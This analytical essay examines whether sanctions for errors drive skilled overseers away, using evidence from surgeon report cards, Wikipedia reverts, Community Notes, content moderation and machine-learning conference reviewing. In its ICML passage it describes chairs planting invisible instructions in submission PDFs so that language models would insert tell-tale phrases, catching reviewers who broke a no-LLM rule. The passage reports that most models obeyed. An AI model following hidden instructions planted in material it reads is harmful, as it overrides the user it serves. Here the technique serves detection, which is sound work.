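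Some of the work they gave up was diagnosis rather than treatment. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), some Pennsylvania radiologists said they had stopped reading mammograms. A radiologist resembles an overseer more closely than a surgeon does, because she has to judge whether something is wrong, and a tumour she misses may come to light years later.

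There are good reasons to discount the survey's numbers, especially the predictions. Of the 50 per cent who expected to cut back, 19 percentage points came from doctors who were only "somewhat likely" to. Doctors' organisations were also lobbying for caps on damages, which gave their members a political reason to predict that they would cut back. The 42 per cent who said they had already cut back are better evidence because they were describing past behaviour, but that figure counts a surgeon who gave up one rare operation the same as one who gave up half her work.

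Records of actual departures showed only a small increase. Several of the same researchers used insurance records from 1993 to 2002 for *Changes in Physician Supply and Scope of Practice During a Malpractice Crisis* (2007). Claims Journal's *Study: Malpractice Crisis had Little Effect on Pa. Doctor Supply* (2007) reports that an average of 16 per cent of high-risk specialists stopped practising in the state each year during the crisis, compared with 15 per cent before it. These figures can't confirm or refute doctors' reports of avoiding risky work, because they count doctors rather than procedures and end before the survey.

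PsychiatryOnline describes a national survey, begun in 2002, in which 34 per cent of doctors in states with an insurance crisis had started referring complex cases to others, compared with 24 per cent in other states. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the crisis accounts for only about 10 of the 34 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of this was a response to penalties for errors. Premiums depend mostly on the kind of work a doctor does, so doctors may drop risky work to save on insurance. But specialists who had been sued by a patient in the previous three years were more likely than others to plan further cuts, which suggests that being accused matters too.

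### Do the best avoid hard cases more?

In the example of the two reviewers, the novice has the stronger reason to avoid hard cases. Taking a hard case instead of an easy one raises his chance of error by 36 percentage points, compared with 11 for the expert. If their employer catches half of all errors and charges 100 for each one caught, the hard case costs him an extra 18 on average and her an extra 5.50. The expert has the stronger reason only if each sanction hurts her at least 3.3 times as much as it hurts him.

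A skilled overseer may avoid hard cases if she has more reputation to lose, but an established reputation may also protect her. The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman argued in 1913 that only a surgeon with a secure reputation could risk desperate operations, because so many of the patients would die.

The New York survey supports Codman. Burack et al. found that 62 per cent of surgeons had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting. Refusal was more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year. These surgeons may have been less skilled, but they also had more to fear from a single death. One death adds 2 percentage points to the raw death rate of a surgeon with 50 patients, but only a third of a point to that of a surgeon with 300.

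Glance and colleagues used records of 51,750 New York bypass patients from 1997 to 1999 to test whether better surgeons avoid high-risk patients (*Health Services Research*, 2008). They judged each surgeon by the ratio of actual to expected deaths. Sicker patients tended to have better surgeons. For every 10 percentage points of extra risk of death, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower. If the ratio measures skill correctly, this difference would save about five lives in every thousand operations on patients with a 15 per cent risk of death. The pattern also held among surgeons in the same hospital, according to *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a summary of the study.

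This is evidence against the idea that the best surgeons avoid hard cases more than their colleagues do, but it has some weaknesses. Healthcare Economist's *Are High-Quality Cardiac Surgeons Less Likely to Operate on High-Risk Patients?* (2007) suggests that the surgeons with the best ratios may have been the ones who recorded their patients as sicker than they were, and that the best surgeons may have been close to retirement and cared less about ratings. The study also began years after the report cards did, so the best surgeons could have cut back on hard cases more than anyone else and still have been doing more of them.

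Dranove and colleagues did compare patients before and after, but by hospital rather than by surgeon. Bypass patients became healthier at ordinary hospitals in the two states, while patients at teaching hospitals stayed about as sick as before. If teaching hospitals are better, the hospitals that avoided sick patients were less able to treat them. Even so, sick patients as a group did worse, so any benefit from going to better hospitals did not make up for the treatment they lost.

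Hospitals can also move hard cases to their best surgeons. Zhang describes a New York hospital that reviewed its surgery after the report cards appeared. Its most skilled surgeon was busy with planned operations, so most of the urgent and difficult ones went to two surgeons without good training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired someone to take over some of the planned operations, gave its best surgeon more time for difficult cases, and told the other two to stop doing bypasses.

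Zhang's study comes closest to showing the best surgeons avoiding hard cases. New York planned to publish ratings only for hospitals, but a newspaper sued for the surgeons' results and published them in December 1991. When only the hospital is rated, it benefits from giving its riskiest patients to its best surgeons, who have little reason to object. Once surgeons are rated individually, they may refuse those patients. To test this, Zhang used 10,282 bypass operations from 1986 to 1993 on patients who had arrived through the emergency department after a heart attack and so had little chance to choose a surgeon.

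Across the state, neither kind of report card changed which surgeons in a hospital treated the riskiest patients. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, however, risky patients began to get better surgeons after the hospital ratings. Their surgeons' death rates fell by about 0.2 percentage points relative to those of other patients' surgeons. This improvement disappeared after the surgeon ratings. The effect had shrunk considerably when Zhang left out the very best surgeons, so much of it came from sending risky patients to them. Plausibly, then, the best surgeons treated fewer risky patients once the ratings named them.

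Zhang attributes the difference partly to competition, because hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn had more rivals and so more to lose from a bad rating. But the effect appeared only when the analysis split the state into regions, and one of several regions could stand out by chance. Even if the effect is real, the surgeon ratings only cancelled a recent improvement, leaving risky patients no less likely to get a good surgeon than before any ratings existed.

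## Being sanctioned for good work: content moderation and volunteer review

Wikipedia editors and social media moderators can seldom be judged by anything as solid as a surgeon's count of patient deaths, which nobody disputes even if her rating is unfair. Other people decide whether an editor or moderator was right, and those people may know less about the subject. For example, a chemist who corrects an article about solvents may find the next day that a hobbyist has put the mistake back.

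False sanctions are therefore especially dangerous in this kind of work. In the earlier example of three reviewers, penalising 2 per cent of correct judgements was enough to make the expert leave before the novice.

### What happens after a revert

Wikipedia's volunteers write articles and check one another's work. Anyone who dislikes an edit can revert it, which restores the article to an earlier state and takes much less effort than making the edit. A revert is a mild error sanction because it wipes out the editor's work but costs her no money.

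*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 Wikipedia edits that someone else had reverted with 200,000 that had not been reverted, each by a different registered editor. It excluded reverts labelled as vandalism. In the week after the edit, reverted editors became less active by about 0.1 standard deviations, while the others became more active by about 0.3. A reverted editor's odds of still editing eight weeks later were roughly half those of a similar editor who had not been reverted.

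Being reverted discouraged newcomers most. Reverted editors with more than a year's experience were again as active as their unreverted peers within two weeks, but those with less than a month's experience took more than four weeks. Reverts by experienced editors also discouraged people more than reverts by new ones. Experienced editors may be less tactful, or they may be better at spotting people who do harm and driving them away, which would be favourable selection.

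The editors who stayed seemed to improve. The share of their edits that other people reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from about 11 per cent. This was partly because reverted editors became more cautious and began making smaller changes than the comparison group, which is a form of task avoidance, like a surgeon turning down risky patients.

To see whether caution was the whole explanation, Halfaker and colleagues multiplied the number of words an editor added each day by the number of later revisions those words survived. Someone who adds 50 words that last through ten revisions scores 500. Reverted editors' scores rose more than the comparison group's, even counting those who had quit. Reverts drove people away, but the total amount of lasting work still went up, which is evidence against the third premise of the claim.

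That result may make reverts look better than they are. The researchers picked editors just after a rejection, and these editors, like New York's flagged hospitals, would probably have done better afterwards anyway. They picked the comparison group at a good moment, and its revert rate rose over the following weeks, as one would expect if luck were evening out.

The gain was also smaller for editors who had been highly productive before the revert. If editors do learn from reverts, it is mostly the less skilled editors who benefit. But the study didn't test whether the best editors were more likely to quit.

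### The newcomers Wikipedia lost

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, asked whether rejection had been driving away worthwhile newcomers or only vandals. Their coders read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people who damaged articles for fun, people who meant well but achieved little, and people who made valuable contributions. The researchers called the last two groups desirable.

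Among desirable newcomers, a revert in their first editing session cut the odds of staying by about 39 per cent, and a deletion cut them by about 55 per cent. Staying meant editing again two to six months later. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers with a reverted edit rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, while the share who stayed fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

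These two changes happened together, but the reverts can explain only a small part of the fall. Out of every 100 desirable newcomers, about 12 more had an edit reverted in 2007 than in 2006. At the 2006 retention rate, only about three of those 12 would have stayed even without the revert. So if the reverts drove away all 12, the share who stayed would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, but it dropped by 14. Deletions of new articles may account for some of the rest. The researchers also found that retention got worse over the years for reasons unrelated to any newcomer's rejections.

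It isn't clear that rejection put off desirable newcomers more than undesirable ones. A revert cut the odds of staying by about half among all newcomers, including vandals, which was slightly more than among desirable newcomers alone. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the two groups overlap too much for a sharp comparison, since about four in five newcomers were desirable.

"Desirable" is also a broad label that includes well-meaning people whose edits weren't useful. The researchers' impression was that most rejections of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings of Wikipedia's norms, and many of the reverts were correct by those norms. Wikipedia could still have lost skilled people this way. A botanist who doesn't know how to cite a source may break the rules on her first day, but she could learn them in a week, much faster than the editor who reverts her could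 learn botany.

Newcomers who wanted to dispute a revert often got no answer. In 2010, editors who had reverted newcomers by hand replied to 56 per cent of the discussions those newcomers opened, while editors using Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied to 7 per cent. Crowdworkers also complained that requesters ignored their messages. Reverts made with such software clearly discouraged newcomers more than reverts made by hand. For desirable newcomers alone, the estimate is so imprecise that the extra harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost total.

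### Disagreement mistaken for error

Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues (2009), in *A Jury of Your Peers*, used about 1.4 million edits to test whether editors learn from experience, which should lead others to revert them less often. Across all editors, reverts became rarer with experience. But among those who lasted at least a year, the rate hardly changed from their first weeks onwards. The average had improved because the editors who were reverted most dropped out.

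That looks like favourable selection if reverts are a sign of bad work, which to some extent they are. Editors whose last 20 edits had survived well were less likely to have the next one reverted. This evidence is partly circular, because the measure of quality is whether other editors left the words alone. But the researchers found some outside support for the measure, since articles whose editors scored well on it were slightly more likely to move up in Wikipedia's own quality grades.

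Wikipedia editors were also more likely to revert an edit if it removed the words of more people with a recent interest in the article. The chance of a revert reached about a half for edits that removed the words of the most such people. The effect was just as strong when the edit came from an experienced editor with high-quality work, even though Wikipedia discourages people from treating articles as their own. Some of these reverts must have been justified, since good editors sometimes cut good sentences, but the number of people who lost words should not have mattered if reverts depended only on quality.

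An expert who rewrites a muddled article will annoy more people than a novice who corrects the spelling. Her record of reverted edits may then look worse than his because she takes on more contentious work.

### Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and they rate one another's notes. They therefore oversee both the posts and each other's work.

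X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing the Auditors*, the scoring algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four things, which it estimates together from the ratings: the overall average, how lenient the rater is, how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and how helpful the note is. If only one political side rates a note helpful, the algorithm attributes those ratings to viewpoint and gives the note a low helpfulness score. A note needs a score of at least 0.4 to appear under the post, and a note that scores below −0.05 is labelled "Not Helpful".

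Few notes reach 0.4. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data up to June 2026) found that 9.4 per cent of notes ended up as Helpful, 3.5 per cent ended up as Not Helpful, and 87.1 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. So usually nothing happens to a note, which wastes the writer's time but doesn't count against her.

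A Not Helpful note counts against its writer. In 2022 Twitter announced that contributors who repeatedly wrote such notes could be temporarily locked out of writing. New contributors would also have to earn the right to write by rating other people's notes reliably. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, a writer loses the right to submit notes if at least three of her last five are Not Helpful.

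This rule allows for the occasional false sanction. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 9 per cent of human-written notes with enough ratings to judge end up as Not Helpful. If each of a writer's notes independently has a 9 per cent chance of that label, the chance that at least three out of five get it is about 0.6 per cent. If each note has a 30 per cent chance, that figure rises to 16 per cent. The rule is much harsher on someone who is right about a subject on which most raters are wrong, because her notes on it will tend to be labelled Not Helpful together.

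An older copy of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* documentation describes a stricter test for raters who also write notes. Their ratings of other people's notes counted in the final round of scoring only if they had written at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Miller and colleagues put the recent averages for human writers at about 10 per cent Helpful and 9 per cent Not Helpful, which would fall far short of that ratio.

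It is hard to say how many rejected notes were good, because there is no independent record of which notes are helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running X's published algorithm on simulated notes whose helpfulness they had set themselves. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish only about 1 per cent of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it failed to publish more than 40 per cent, even though all the simulated raters were honest. A good author should therefore expect many of her notes to go unpublished. This doesn't mean that X punishes 40 per cent of good work, because most unpublished notes on X are still waiting for more ratings.

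Some raters on X also have other aims. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Telegram users have organised to get published notes taken down.

### Going along with the majority

Volunteers can protect themselves from sanctions by agreeing with everyone else. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater as giving a weighted average of her own opinion and the consensus she expects. Suppose she thinks a note deserves 0.9 and expects the consensus to be 0.3. If she gives her own view 80 per cent of the weight, she reports 0.78. If fear of losing her standing cuts that to 40 per cent, she reports 0.54, so the system gets less of her own judgement even though she hasn't left.

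To see whether this happens, they compared ratings from before and after September 2022, when X began tying contributors' rights to agreement with the final verdict. Contributors with minority viewpoints moved towards the majority. They also gave controversial notes a smaller share of their ratings than other contributors did, by about 7.5 percentage points. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating she gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

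The last finding could be good news, because people whose ratings depend less on their politics may be judging the notes more fairly, which was the purpose of the rule. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate, because Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022, the programme began to expand quickly, and its definition of a helpful note became looser at about the same time. The retreat from controversial notes is better evidence of caution, although the same events could have contributed to it. Holding a minority view also isn't a skill, so the study is relevant to skilled overseers only to the extent that they are the ones who disagree with the crowd for good reasons.

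### Just above and just below the line

A smaller share of note writers now stay for long. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 40 per cent of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later. The figure fell to 34 per cent for those who started in the first half of 2024, and to 31 per cent for those who started in the second half.

Which authors leave matters more than how many, because the most prolific 1 per cent have written 36 per cent of all Helpful notes since 2024. If a tenth of that group quit, X would lose only 0.1 per cent of its authors but about 3.6 per cent of its Helpful notes. These authors may not be the most accurate, though.

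To test whether rejection drives authors away, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above X's 0.4 cutoff for publication with people whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the cutoff should be about equally good, and chance mostly decides which ones X publishes. The comparison is therefore a natural experiment on undeserved rejection, though the rejection is mild.

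The researchers had only each note's final score, and X may have published a note earlier and then withdrawn it, so they used the jump in the chance of publication at a score of 0.4 to estimate the effect of being published at all. They also left out notes within 0.01 of that threshold, because X doesn't withdraw a published note until its score falls to 0.39.

About 69 per cent of authors just below the publication threshold wrote another note. Publication raised that by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. The current version of the paper calls the effect unclear, though an earlier version was more confident. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that having a first note published made an author 5 per cent more likely to write another, which appeared to confirm that publication motivates people. The new estimate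 is larger, but it is compatible with either no effect or quite a big one.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether better authors mind rejection more, because all the authors near the line had written notes of similar quality. First-time authors also have no earlier notes to measure their ability by. A follow-up could look at authors with long records whose later notes landed near the line, and check whether those with the best records stopped sooner after a near miss.

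Volunteers may be leaving for other reasons as well. In September 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes, and by June 2026 the company's own AI writer was producing 52 per cent of the Helpful ones. Miller and colleagues found that when it and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the AI's note came first 60 per cent of the time. Volunteers may well stop writing if software keeps getting there first. But the drop in retention from 40 to 34 per cent came before the AI writers. Volunteers also don't write only to be published. When a fault in May 2025 briefly hid all notes from X's users, the number of contributors fell, but only to 57 per cent of its usual level.

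### Paid moderators

Paid content moderators have more to lose. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described the Phoenix office of a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions to produce an accuracy score, with a target of 95 per cent. Moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors a week. One complained that the score measured only agreement with the auditor, so if both wrongly decided to leave up a post that was obviously selling heroin, the decision counted as correct.

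Small samples make such scores noisy, and auditors' mistakes make them less accurate. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, three errors put a moderator below 95 per cent. The table shows how often that happens if the auditor makes no mistakes, and if the auditor catches every real error but also rejects 2 per cent of correct decisions.

| Moderator's true accuracy | Weeks below target, auditor always right | Weeks below target, auditor rejects 2% of correct decisions |
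|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 19% |
| 97% | 19% | 45% |
| 90% | 89% | 94% |

The auditor's mistakes hardly affect the weakest moderator, who misses the target nearly every week anyway. They make the best moderator miss it about one week in five instead of about once a year. She still misses it much less often than the weakest, so she would leave first only if she had much better alternatives or took each miss much harder. That might be true of an able moderator who could find other work at similar pay.

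When moderators work quickly, it is harder to tell whether a mistake reflects a lack of skill. Moderators interviewed in India in 2025 said they had 15 to 20 seconds for each decision, or 180 to 240 decisions an hour. An auditor who spends two minutes on the same post may notice a slur in the background that almost anyone would miss in 20 seconds.

There seem to be no public figures on whether accurate moderators leave sooner than inaccurate ones, and overall turnover can't show whether sanctions drive the accurate ones out. The work involves watching violence and abuse, often for low pay, so people have good reason to quit even without audits. Trauma may also cause errors. A moderator who is sleeping badly because of what she has seen may make more mistakes, get a lower score and then resign, and the records would make it look as if the score had driven her out. A heavier workload can also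 raise both errors and resignations. Low pay pushes out people with good alternatives whether or not they face sanctions.

Contractors could separate these causes with records they probably already have. If the auditor's sample is random, moderators with the same long-run accuracy fall just below or just above 95 per cent in a given week by chance. Both groups see the same material, earn the same pay and work at the same speed. If more of those who fell below leave in the following months, the sanction is the likely reason. Repeating the comparison separately for moderators with high and low long-run accuracy would show which group the sanction drives out faster.

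## Punishing neglect when service is compulsory: peer review

A content moderator who resents her auditor can resign, and a Wikipedia editor can stop editing. But most of the big machine-learning conferences now expect authors to review papers, so a researcher who wants to stop reviewing may have to stop submitting her own work.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. A conference sends each submission to several other researchers, who read it without pay and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An area chair, usually someone more senior, weighs their reviews, and the programme chairs who run the conference make the final decision. They can also desk-reject a paper, which means rejecting it for breaking a rule, regardless of its quality. The main punishment for bad reviewers is now desk rejection of their own papers.

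### How reviewing became compulsory

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Volunteers could not keep up. The computer-vision conference CVPR had about 9,000 reviewers in 2024 but more than 30,000 authors, and its chairs thought it unfair that so many people benefited from reviewing without doing any. For 2025 they required all authors to review if asked, except those on parental leave, in military service or from other fields.

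ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language technology conferences, first tried a gentler rule. From April 2024, at least one author of each submission had to volunteer to review. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) explains that some big labs then named the same senior author on all their papers, so they used far more reviewing than they supplied. Asking prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions made the rules complicated and didn't solve the problem. In May 2025, ACL Rolling Review copied CVPR and required every qualified author to be available to review. To qualify, an author needed at least two papers at the main language technology conferences and a third at one of them or at another major conference.

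The duty to review was at first less strict than it sounds. *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, Ramos's summary of the conference's opening session, reports that authors could opt out by form or email without giving a reason. A year later, ACL Rolling Review was much stricter. Submissions had jumped, and *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) told authors that the organisers could not reduce anyone's load. Those who found the load too heavy could withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

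### Why few people would leave over the sanction

Compulsory service changes the break-even calculation because a reviewer who stays gains the chance to publish. Suppose publishing at a conference is worth 100 to a researcher, publishing at her next-best venue is worth 60, and reviewing takes time worth 10. She is better off by 30 if she submits and reviews. Now suppose the conference threatens to reject her paper if it finds her reviews irresponsible, in which case she would send the paper to the other venue. If the chance of such a rejection is *q*, submitting is worth 90 − 40*q*, which is more than 60 as long as *q* is below 75 per cent. Even a very unfair system wouldn't drive her out, because the sanction only takes away the chance to publish at the conference, which she would also lose by leaving.

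A famous professor may care much less where she publishes. If the conference is worth 65 to her and the alternative 60, she gains 5 from submitting and loses 10 from reviewing, so the duty to review drives her elsewhere even if nobody ever punishes reviewers. The sanction matters only for people in between. Someone who values the conference at 72 would stay without the sanction and leave once *q* passed about 17 per cent. Shame, harm to co-authors and bans on future submissions would all lower these thresholds, but the actual risk of rejection has been far below them.

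A more likely response is to stay and do as little as possible. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison". Zhong argues that some drafted reviewers played only a minor part in their own papers and can't judge machine-learning research in general, while others have no time that month. They mainly want to keep their own papers from being rejected, so they write whatever will pass. The argument is plausible, and if it's right, conferences could lose a good reviewer's skill even though she still reviews. But Zhong concedes that the paper has no numerical results to support its proposals.

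### The first rejections

CVPR 2025 let area chairs flag a review as "highly irresponsible" but told them to do so sparingly. Its examples were one-sentence reviews, reviews written by a language model, and reviews that were irrelevant or missed a substantial part of the paper. The chairs ruled out flagging reviewers who had misunderstood something, missed a small part or disagreed with everyone else. In the end they rejected 19 papers they would otherwise have accepted, as ACL Rolling Review confirms. CVPR also planned to share each reviewer's record privately with other conferences.

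Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, describe a milder penalty for lateness. A late reviewer and her co-authors could not see the reviews of their own papers until she had finished her reviewing. At worst they lost the first five days of the period for replying to reviews. The chairs reserved desk rejection for gross negligence, and used it only after telling the reviewer what was wrong and giving her a chance to fix it. NeurIPS reports 11 cases, in a year with 20,518 reviewers. NeurIPS has since judged the scheme a success, and its *Refining the Review Cycle* extends it to area chairs in 2026, with possible bans from taking part in future.

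The language-technology conference EMNLP used the narrowest test in 2025. It punished only reviewers who were assigned at least three papers from the start, submitted no reviews despite repeated reminders, and reported neither an emergency nor a delay. Of 13,048 reviewers, 69 (about one in 190) met all these conditions. A forum user, Sylvia, reports that 82 papers were rejected as a result, but the chairs' statement does not include that figure. The chairs warned that later rounds would also penalize people who did some of their reviews but not enough.

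ICLR's announced policy went further. After complaints about reviews written by language models, ICLR said that reviewers could have their own papers rejected if they posted very poor reviews containing false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. The chairs promised to report on the papers they rejected. Their retrospective, ICLR (2026), reports 779 desk rejections for all procedural and content violations but doesn't say whether any were for bad reviewing. It says that area chairs were warned when two detection programs classified a review as entirely machine-written, and that reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality will be removed from the pool.

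Removal is an odd penalty for neglecting compulsory work, because it mainly punishes conscientious reviewers who value the role. A reviewer who never wanted the job might welcome removal, unless she also loses the right to submit papers.

### The ICML rejections

By far the largest set of rejections came in 2026 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that each reviewer worked under one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, so those who broke the ban had agreed to it.

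To catch them, the chairs hid text in the PDF of every submission. Human readers couldn't see it, but it instructed language models to include two particular phrases in the review. The chairs drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the odds of any given pair were less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases. A person then checked every suspicious review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was only pointing it out.

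The chairs put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at 0.0001. The method was less reliable at catching guilty reviewers. In the chairs' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but the trick was public for almost the whole reviewing period, and anyone who knew about it could avoid it. So the method caught careless rule-breakers, and honest reviewers had almost nothing to fear. In the break-even formula, *f* is close to zero even though *d* may be low, a combination that helps keep people who follow the rules.

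Agarwal and colleagues originally wrote that the 497 rejected papers had been submitted by 506 reciprocal reviewers, authors whom a paper had put forward to review in return for its own reviews. A correction on 26 March changed the number of reviewers to 398.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 795 | Reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews |
| 506 | Everyone who wrote those reviews |
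| 398 | Those among the 506 who were the reciprocal reviewer for a paper still under consideration |
| 108 | The rest of the 506 |
| 497 | Papers rejected because of the 398, about 2% of submissions |
| 51 | Those among the 506 who used a language model for more than half their reviews, and whom ICML removed from the pool |

The 108 had broken the same promise as the 398 but seem to have lost no papers over it, because none of them was the reciprocal reviewer for an active submission. ICML also lost some labour by punishing reviewers. It deleted the offending reviews, area chairs had to look for replacements, and the chairs expected some of the punished reviewers to stop answering messages.

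### Neglect, rule-breaking and wrong judgement

Neglect as defined so far covers both failing to do the work and breaking the rules about how to do it. The distinction matters here because a reviewer who breaks the rules can still write a good review. Agarwal and colleagues state that they were not judging the quality of the reviews they deleted.

| Where | What can cost a reviewer her papers | What the rule punishes |
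|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Missing, one-sentence or irrelevant reviews, or reviews by a language model | Neglect and rule-breaking |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Grossly negligent reviews that she doesn't fix after a warning | Neglect |
| EMNLP 2025 | Handing in none of her reviews | Neglect |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2026 | Failing to register or fill in a checklist on time | Rule-breaking |
| ICML 2026 | Using a language model after agreeing not to | Rule-breaking |
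| ICLR 2026 | Very poor reviews with false claims or invented references | Partly wrong judgement |

The ACL entry comes from ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* (2025), which makes desk rejection automatic for missed paperwork. A brilliant reviewer can forget a form, but she can also avoid the penalty by keeping track of deadlines. The same is true of nearly every rule in the table. How often someone is punished under these rules depends on their diligence and honesty, and very little on whether they can spot a flawed proof.

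ICLR's threat is the exception. Inventing a reference is careless at best, but a reviewer who writes that a theorem is false may have made an honest mistake, or may be right when the authors and the area chair are wrong. ICML's standing rules are also broader than its practice. Its *Peer-review Ethics* counts "low-quality reviews" as neglect without defining them, and allows the chairs to reject every paper the reviewer has written. If a conference began enforcing such rules against ordinary bad reviews, the argument that penalties drive out skilled reviewers would apply much more directly.

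Organisers have good reason to hold back, because nobody has a list of correct decisions to check reviews against. Zhong cites experiments at NeurIPS in which two separate teams reviewed the same papers. The teams agreed most on which papers were clearly bad and much less on the rest, including papers that one team thought outstanding. Disagreeing with colleagues about a borderline paper is therefore little evidence that a reviewer has poor judgement, and she may be the only one who read it properly. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected some papers with high ratings because area chairs had found serious faults that the reviewers had missed.

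Zhong thinks conferences are now too cautious. Desk rejection is so harsh that they can use it only when the proof is beyond dispute, so a reviewer who tells every author to run more experiments goes unpunished. Zhong proposes a points system instead. A standard review might earn one point, and five points might be exchanged for a release from reviewing. A reviewer would lose points if almost all of the paper's other reviewers agreed that her review was unacceptable and the area chair confirmed it. She could appeal, and a wrong decision would take away a few points rather than a year's work.

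Small penalties limit the harm from each mistake, and bad reviewers are now rarely punished for anything except failing to submit a review. But a vote among reviewers has the same problem as Wikipedia reverts and Community Notes, where the person who knows most can appear to be wrong. Paid exemptions are risky too. Zhong suspects that people who would pay a high price to avoid reviewing wouldn't have reviewed well anyway, but some of them may be excellent reviewers who are busy.

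Authors can also punish reviewers for honest judgements. At ICLR 2026, a malicious user exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of reviewers for a large share of the submissions. The organisers immediately began to receive reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, which put reviewers under pressure to change their scores. The organisers returned all scores to what they had been before authors replied, and gave every paper a new area chair. These threats resemble those in Dal Bó and colleagues' model, which come from someone whom a correct decision would hurt. NeurIPS noticed in 2025 that, even without a leak, some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while saying nothing or staying critical in private.

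### Co-authors who did nothing wrong

A paper may have ten authors, and rejecting it because one of them neglected to review punishes all ten. Suppose a student's first paper lists a professor who gave some advice, and the professor ignores three requests to review. Rejecting the paper also punishes the student, who may need the publication far more than the professor does.

EMNLP's chairs admitted this when authors appealed. They replied that they had published the penalty in advance, that every author had been asked to confirm availability for reviewing, and that area chairs had contacted the offenders personally. They also conceded that the policy's wording about being unable to "commit" work to EMNLP could have been clearer that this meant desk rejection. Some authors had offered to take the offender's name off the paper. The chairs seriously considered this but refused because their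 association's authorship rules did not allow it.

That fairly answers the charge of penalising people without warning, and dropping a real contributor from a paper would be dishonest. It doesn't explain why the conference should punish this paper when it could have barred the reviewer from submitting new ones. The better defence is that shared punishment gives co-authors a reason to press each other to finish their reviews. ACL Rolling Review tells the submitting author to check that everyone on the team has done so. This may work well among equals, but few students can make a professor finish a review.

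ICML's rule was somewhat fairer, because a paper was penalized only for the misconduct of its own reciprocal reviewer. ICLR 2026 had a similar rule, and Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, worked out how authors should respond to it. They assign each author a probability of being found irresponsible and show that nominating the most reliable author on each paper minimizes the expected number of papers lost. But if a lab's most reliable author is on every paper, she is nominated for all of them, and the lab could lose them all if she is found irresponsible.

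Suppose a lab has ten papers with the same professor on all of them and a different student on each. The professor has a 1 per cent chance of being found irresponsible, and each student has a 2 per cent chance. If the lab always nominates the professor, it loses 0.1 papers on average, against 0.2 if it nominates the students. But nominating the professor also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing all ten papers at once, which is practically impossible with the students. Song and colleagues therefore study limits on how often a lab should nominate the same person. Their model contains no data on what labs actually do. If labs follow the advice, the rule will favour reliable reviewers, who may or may not be the best judges.

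### What happens to the skilled reviewers

No conference seems to have published figures showing whether its better reviewers have left, cut back or stopped trying since the sanctions began. The available figures only count people, and growth in submissions affects those counts so much that it obscures any other effect.

| ACL Rolling Review | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
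| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

The flat number of area chairs doesn't show that experts stayed away. Becoming an area chair takes years of publications, so the number couldn't have kept up with a sudden jump in submissions even if every expert had stayed. Both months also fall after the sanctions began, so they can't be used to compare before and after. The average reviewer may well have become less experienced, since ACL Rolling Review responded to the shortage by lowering its standard for reviewers. NeurIPS also had more first-time area chairs in 2025, which it attributed to the conference's size.

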